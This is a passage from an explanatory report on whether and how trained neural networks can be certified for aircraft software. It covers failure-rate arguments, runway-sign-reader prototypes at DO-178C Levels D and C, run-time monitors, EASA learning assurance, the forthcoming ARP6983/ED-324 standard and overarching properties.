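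Neither side of this exchange discussed machine learning. In August 2023, Pai (2023) asked the System Safety mailing list, in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, whether a trained model has a failure rate. Pai was involved in drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, and the drafters were split on the question, as engineers had been over ordinary software. EASA had accepted failure rates for models in its draft guidance, which Pai thought contradicted its position that software has none. No answer from Daniels has come to light, so his view is unknown.

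Members of the list had already disagreed about how far trained models differ from other software. Jones (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, called the models "essentially programs". Hunter (2019), replying in the same thread, thought it too early to dismiss their failures as just software failures.

Pai's 2025 paper explains how a deterministic model can have a failure probability. The model's answer to each input is fixed, but nobody knows which input will come next. The failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. Suppose a network always fails when the sun is low and is otherwise right. If 1% of pictures at one airport show a low sun, the network's failure probability there is 1%. At another airport it might be 10% with the same weights, because the failure probability depends on the surroundings as well as the model.

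### A worked example with runway signs

Pai applies this to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The network examines 12 successive pictures, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in no more than 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. Pai sets a limit of one miss in ten for individual pictures. If the pictures were independent, the chance of seven or more misses out of 12 would be about 5 in 100,000, well within the target.

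But successive pictures from a moving aircraft are not independent. Glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network gets all 12 right or all 12 wrong, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai acknowledges that the pictures are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements. Developers must then check the system on realistic sequences. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the 2-in-10,000 target would take 15,000 independent taxi operations without a miss. The 12 pictures from one approach would count as a single trial.

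### Applying the two positions to trained models

Daniels and Tudor wrote about software in general, and Ladkin was replying to them, so applying either position to a network like this is an inference. Daniels and Tudor's counterexample would not apply to the network itself, because a frozen network of the usual kind stores nothing between inputs. In that respect it resembles the interlock they were willing to exempt. Their objection about the environment would be stronger for the network than for most software, because a camera image depends on weather, light, dirt on the lens and many other conditions that developers may not think to record.

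Formal methods, the proposed alternative to statistical evidence, would also be difficult to use for networks that interpret images. They need a precise statement of what the software should do, which developers struggle to write for these networks. Rejecting statistical evidence would therefore leave little to replace it.

A tester could apply Ladkin's conditions to the sign detector by treating each approach to a sign as a trial, clearing the stored pictures before each one, and sampling the airports and weather in which the system will operate. This could support a modest target, though not 10⁻⁹. In his 2024 paper, Ladkin wrote that statistical techniques could theoretically be used on trained models but remained controversial for safety-related software.

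Retraining changes the function that the detector computes, so it may fail on pictures that it previously handled correctly. On either view, a developer who retrained the detector to recognise a new style of sign would have to repeat the 15,000 taxi operations or justify carrying over some of the earlier evidence.

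## What authorities could accept, and for which aircraft functions

Statistical tests can support only modest claims about a trained model, so whether an authority could accept the model depends heavily on what it does in the aircraft. Daniels co-wrote a paper on what automation might do for safety, but it does not settle which functions would suit machine learning.

### Daniels and his co-authors on autonomy

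In *Could the Introduction of Assured Autonomy Change Accident Outcomes?* (2022), Twomey, Hobbs, Daniels and two colleagues analysed accident reports from air traffic control, aviation, road transport and shipping. They considered what might have happened if an autonomous function had replaced or assisted the human operator, and identified areas where this could have materially changed the outcome. They also considered how operators would interact with such functions and how engineers could assure them.

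The paper's abstract names no accident, draws no separate conclusion about aviation and does not specify what assurance the paper assumes. It also does not mention machine learning, and an autonomous function need not use it. MCAS, for example, moved the stabiliser without pilot input and was ordinary code. The paper is therefore no evidence that Daniels considers any particular function a realistic candidate for a trained model.

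Accident reports describe flights on which people failed, but not the many on which a pilot noticed a problem and prevented an accident. An autonomous function might have prevented some of the reported accidents, but it might also have failed to prevent some that pilots did.

Authorities have three main options for a trained model. They could accept DO-178C as it stands for Level D functions, for which it sets no objectives for low-level requirements. They could allow a model to do more if conventional software or equipment limits the harm the model can cause. Or they could recognise a new means of compliance written for machine learning.

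### A runway sign reader at Level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tried the Level D option on a prototype that reads runway signs. A network based on YOLOv2, a compact object detector, draws a box around each sign in images from a camera on the front of the aircraft and classifies the sign as red (a mandatory instruction) or yellow (information). Ordinary text recognition software then reads the words inside the box. The same network could be used in three products with different software levels.

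| Version | What it does | Likely software level |
|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the crew about important signs and can brake the aircraft | C |
| Autonomy | Supplies sign information to a system that steers the aircraft by itself | B or A |

The team built the flight bag version first. They justified Level D by arguing that a failure has only a minor effect, because the pilot can still see the signs and remains in control. This assumes that pilots keep looking for the signs. If they come to rely on the voice, a missed sign could have worse consequences, and the safety assessment would have to cover that.

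The network had to find at least 95% of the signs and process each picture within 100 milliseconds. The team found no public collection of airport sign pictures, so they generated 500 with a flight simulator, using four American airports. They trained the network on 55% of these, used 15% to check it during training and kept 30% for testing. They also took about 50 real pictures from cockpit videos on YouTube. The robustness tests included pictures with dim light, poor visibility, or objects other than signs that had writing on them.

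The network scored above 99% on the simulated and real test pictures combined. This score covers finding a sign and identifying its type, not reading the words. The team called it "precision", but they calculated the share of actual signs that the network found, which most researchers call recall. A false detection in an ordinary picture would not lower it.

The score probably also overstates the network's performance. At first the network did worse on the test pictures than on those used to check it during training. The team studied its failures, corrected or added data, and tested again until it passed, so the test pictures had helped to shape the model. The real pictures were too few to show much by themselves. Even if the network had made no mistakes on 50 independent pictures, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 6% on its error rate, above the 5% that the requirement allowed.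 The team later used the real pictures for further training, so they could no longer serve as independent evidence. The team said it wanted to demonstrate the concept, not to test exhaustively.

They then went through eleven development and verification objectives that apply at Level D. The high-level requirements consisted of the network's written requirements and the training pictures, and colleagues reviewed both. The team traced tests to requirements by sorting the test pictures into folders named after the requirements they covered. They left three objectives to conventional methods: defining the software architecture, loading the program onto the aircraft's computer, and showing that it works there. They ran their own tests on a PC.

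Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a developer can meet all the necessary Level D objectives. Their reasoning is convincing for the steps they left out, because loading a program onto a computer is much the same whether or not it contains a network. But the study was not part of an aircraft project, so no authority had an application to judge. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk on this work, reported that machine learning had no recognised means of compliance at that time, even at low criticality. An authority could still refuse to accept a set of pictures as requirements.

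### Two networks and a comparison for Level C

The safety monitor version needs Level C, so the objectives on low-level requirements and structural coverage apply again. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network and a small program that compares the outputs of the two. If the networks disagree about the type of sign, or place their bounding boxes too far apart, the program marks the output as invalid. The paper argues that each network then needs only Level D assurance, although the overall system is Level C.

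This argument depends on the networks making different mistakes. The second network, Faster R-CNN, first finds likely regions and then classifies them, whereas YOLOv2 does both in one step. Different people developed the two networks in different programming languages, using training pictures from different flight simulators. The requirements also specified different hardware, but the team tested the networks only as models, not on aircraft computers.

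Suppose each network misses 1% of signs. If the misses are independent, both networks will miss about one sign in 10,000. But if snow on the signs causes half of each network's misses, both will miss about one sign in 200, 50 times as many. Both sets of pictures also came from simulators, so the networks could share a weakness on anything that simulators draw badly. The team measured how closely the boxes agreed, which does not show how often both networks miss the same sign.

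The comparison program divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts any result above 0.32. Two boxes of equal size pass even if one is shifted sideways by half its width, since the result is then one third. The team chose the 0.32 threshold to keep the output available more than 95% of the time, not to meet a safety target.

The comparison is most useful when one network reports a sign wrongly, and less useful when the danger is a missing warning. If both networks miss a holding position sign, the program finds no disagreement. If only one misses it, the program blocks the other's correct answer, and the crew may still get no warning unless the system alerts them when the networks disagree.

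The team also linked each picture to written requirements about airports, weather, time of day, distance, camera height and sideways position, so they could see that their data included, for example, 228 pictures in fair weather and 48 in snow. This is a practical form of traceability, but it checks the conditions one at a time. The listed conditions can combine in 1,296 ways, and the published matrix covers 552 pictures. The distances ran from only 10 to 16 metres, although the team said they had kept the original system requirement to recognise signs up to 75 metres away.

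Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 further objectives for Level C. They reported meeting 14 directly, covered four by testing the models instead of the finished program, and justified five by the architecture. Their detailed analysis supports this justification for only four of the five: identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements, covering them with tests, and covering the code's structure. The fifth concerns how parts of the program exchange data and control each other, and the team left it to conventional methods. For the other four, the authority would have to accept that the missing evidence matters less because a second network can catch some of the first one's errors.

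### Conventional monitors

A monitor without machine learning would avoid some of these problems. In this arrangement, called *run-time assurance*, ordinary software checks each output of a complex function against fixed limits and switches to a simpler backup if the output is outside them. Dmitriev and colleagues planned to study ASTM's standard practice for it, F3269. Developers can write requirements for the monitor, trace its code to them and measure structural coverage in the usual way, so the monitor can meet DO-178C at whatever level its function needs.

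The helicopter weight network is a possible case. A monitor could compare the network's estimate with the cautious figure that operators use now, and switch to that figure whenever the estimate was lower by more than a set margin. This would limit the harm from a wrong estimate. But the network is useful because its estimate can differ from the cautious figure, so a narrow margin would also remove most of the benefit.

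For images, it is harder to recognise a bad output without solving the original problem. Ordinary software cannot detect from a picture that a network has missed a sign. It could use the aircraft's position and an airport map to work out which signs should be visible, but this would fail if the map was out of date or the position was wrong.

The monitor's requirements can also be wrong, as the requirements for MCAS were. MCAS was later required to switch off when its two sensors disagree too much. That rule is a simple monitor, and it protects the aircraft only because someone chose a sensible limit for the disagreement.

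### Learning assurance

A new means of compliance could set objectives that suit a trained model in place of the DO-178C objectives it can't meet. EASA developed the idea of learning assurance in two projects with the Swiss company Daedalean, in 2020 and 2021. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests up the other. The projects changed this into a W for machine learning. To reach the middle peak of the W, the team specifies the operating conditions, collects and checks data, then trains and tests the model. They then turn the model into a program for the aircraft's computer and test it again to check that the conversion hasn't degraded its performance.

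Dmitriev and colleagues compared their Level C objectives with EASA's 2023 guidance. The guidance had objectives for testing the trained model, but none that corresponded to tracing low-level requirements or measuring structural coverage. They also found no counterpart for checking that test procedures are correct, which they suggested might be a gap. It is reasonable to omit low-level traceability and structural coverage, since they reveal little about a network. The missing check on test procedures is harder to defend, because learning assurance relies on tests even more than DO-178C does.

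A serious objection to learning assurance is that nobody can verify that some of its requirements have been met. For example, developers are supposed to show how well a model will generalise to new inputs. Some mathematical guarantees limit the error rate on new inputs, but the limit depends on how complex the model is. For a large network with far more weights than training examples, the limit is often above 100%, which makes it useless to engineers.

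Developers can reply that they don't need such guarantees, because separate test data give a usable bound on the error rate that doesn't depend on the size of the network. If a model is tested on *n* independent inputs drawn from the conditions of use, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most its measured error rate plus √(ln 20 / (2*n*)).

| Independent test inputs | Margin to add to the measured error rate |
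|---|---|
| 150 | 10 percentage points |
| 15,000 | 1 percentage point |
| 1.5 million | 0.1 percentage points |

(When a model makes no errors at all, the 3/*n* rule gives a tighter bound.)

This reply deals with the arithmetic, but developers still have to justify the assumption behind it, that the test inputs resemble those the aircraft will meet. They can narrow the problem by restricting the function to stated conditions and switching it off outside them, but someone must still judge whether the data cover those conditions adequately.

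Supporters can fairly answer that DO-178C also relies on judgement, since no reviewer can prove that a set of requirements is complete. Judging a set of pictures is harder, though, because a reviewer can't tell from 48 pictures of signs in snow what the network will do with the next one, whereas a written rule such as the low-fuel limit covers every fuel reading.

### The joint standard and EASA's rules

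In 2019, SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE) to write a standard for machine learning in aeronautical systems. The committee's gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why existing standards cannot be used reliably for machine learning. Dmitriev and colleagues are more optimistic about Level D.

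The standard will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft for comments in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In slides from that month, the committee gave June 2026 as its target for publication (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE had listed 31 December 2026 on the working group's page. No announcement of the finished standard has been found as of early December 2026. An authority would have to recognise the published standard before it could serve as a means of compliance.

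The working group's page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading for frozen networks, which are normally deterministic but hard to predict. A standard that did not distinguish non-determinism from unpredictability could require the wrong evidence.

EASA is writing regulations at the same time. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also extended its guidance to advanced automation and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

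### Overarching properties

American work on *overarching properties* takes a more general approach. The FAA, NASA and industry specialists looked for a few properties that could justify approving any airborne system, however its developers built it. They settled on three:

- *Intent*: the specified behaviour is what people actually want from the system.
- *Correctness*: the system does what its developers specified, under foreseeable operating conditions.
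- *Innocuity*: anything in the system that the specified behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

An applicant would argue for each property with whatever evidence suits the technology. The requirements for MCAS failed on intent, although the software was correct. A developer could use test results to argue that the sign reader is correct. Innocuity would be harder to argue, since nobody can identify the unneeded weights and show that they are harmless.

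The properties allow an applicant to leave out structural coverage when it reveals nothing, but they don't specify how much other evidence is enough. Two inspectors could therefore disagree about the same argument, whereas with a list of objectives everyone at least knows what to produce. There is no known FAA decision to accept the properties as a general means of compliance for machine learning.

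### Functions that might come first

Most of the functions engineers propose involve seeing or predicting things that are hard to describe in rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention perception in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. *Safe Integration of Machine Learning in Aircraft Platforms* (Brown, 2025) uses a theoretical system that warns of obstacles during taxiing. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) also covers more demanding uses, including guidance and control, and detecting and avoiding other aircraft.

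The taxiing functions look more realistic than the rest because the aircraft moves slowly on the ground, it can stop if the system fails, and the crew can look out of the window. If the system only advises, its developer may also be able to argue for Level D. That argument is weaker if the system can brake, since a false detection could stop an aircraft on an active runway. A network that steers an aircraft without a pilot would need Level A or B, and neither the sign reader studies nor the unfinished standard yet offers an accepted way to meet those levels.

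Software that only advises the crew during flight can also affect safety. One system that EASA examined at a conference in September 2026 helps crews compare options when making decisions. Ryan reports that its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, said "the pilot remains the decision-maker". This limits what the software can do directly, but a pilot who is short of time may simply accept a wrong recommendation.

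As of early December 2026, there is no known approval of a trained model for a safety-related function on board an aircraft. Avionics News (2023) reported that Daedalean was developing a camera system whose software met DO-178C, and that the company thought Level C appropriate because the system would only assist the pilot. However, a developer's statement that its system meets the standard is not an approval, and Daedalean said that more autonomous systems were not even close to certification.
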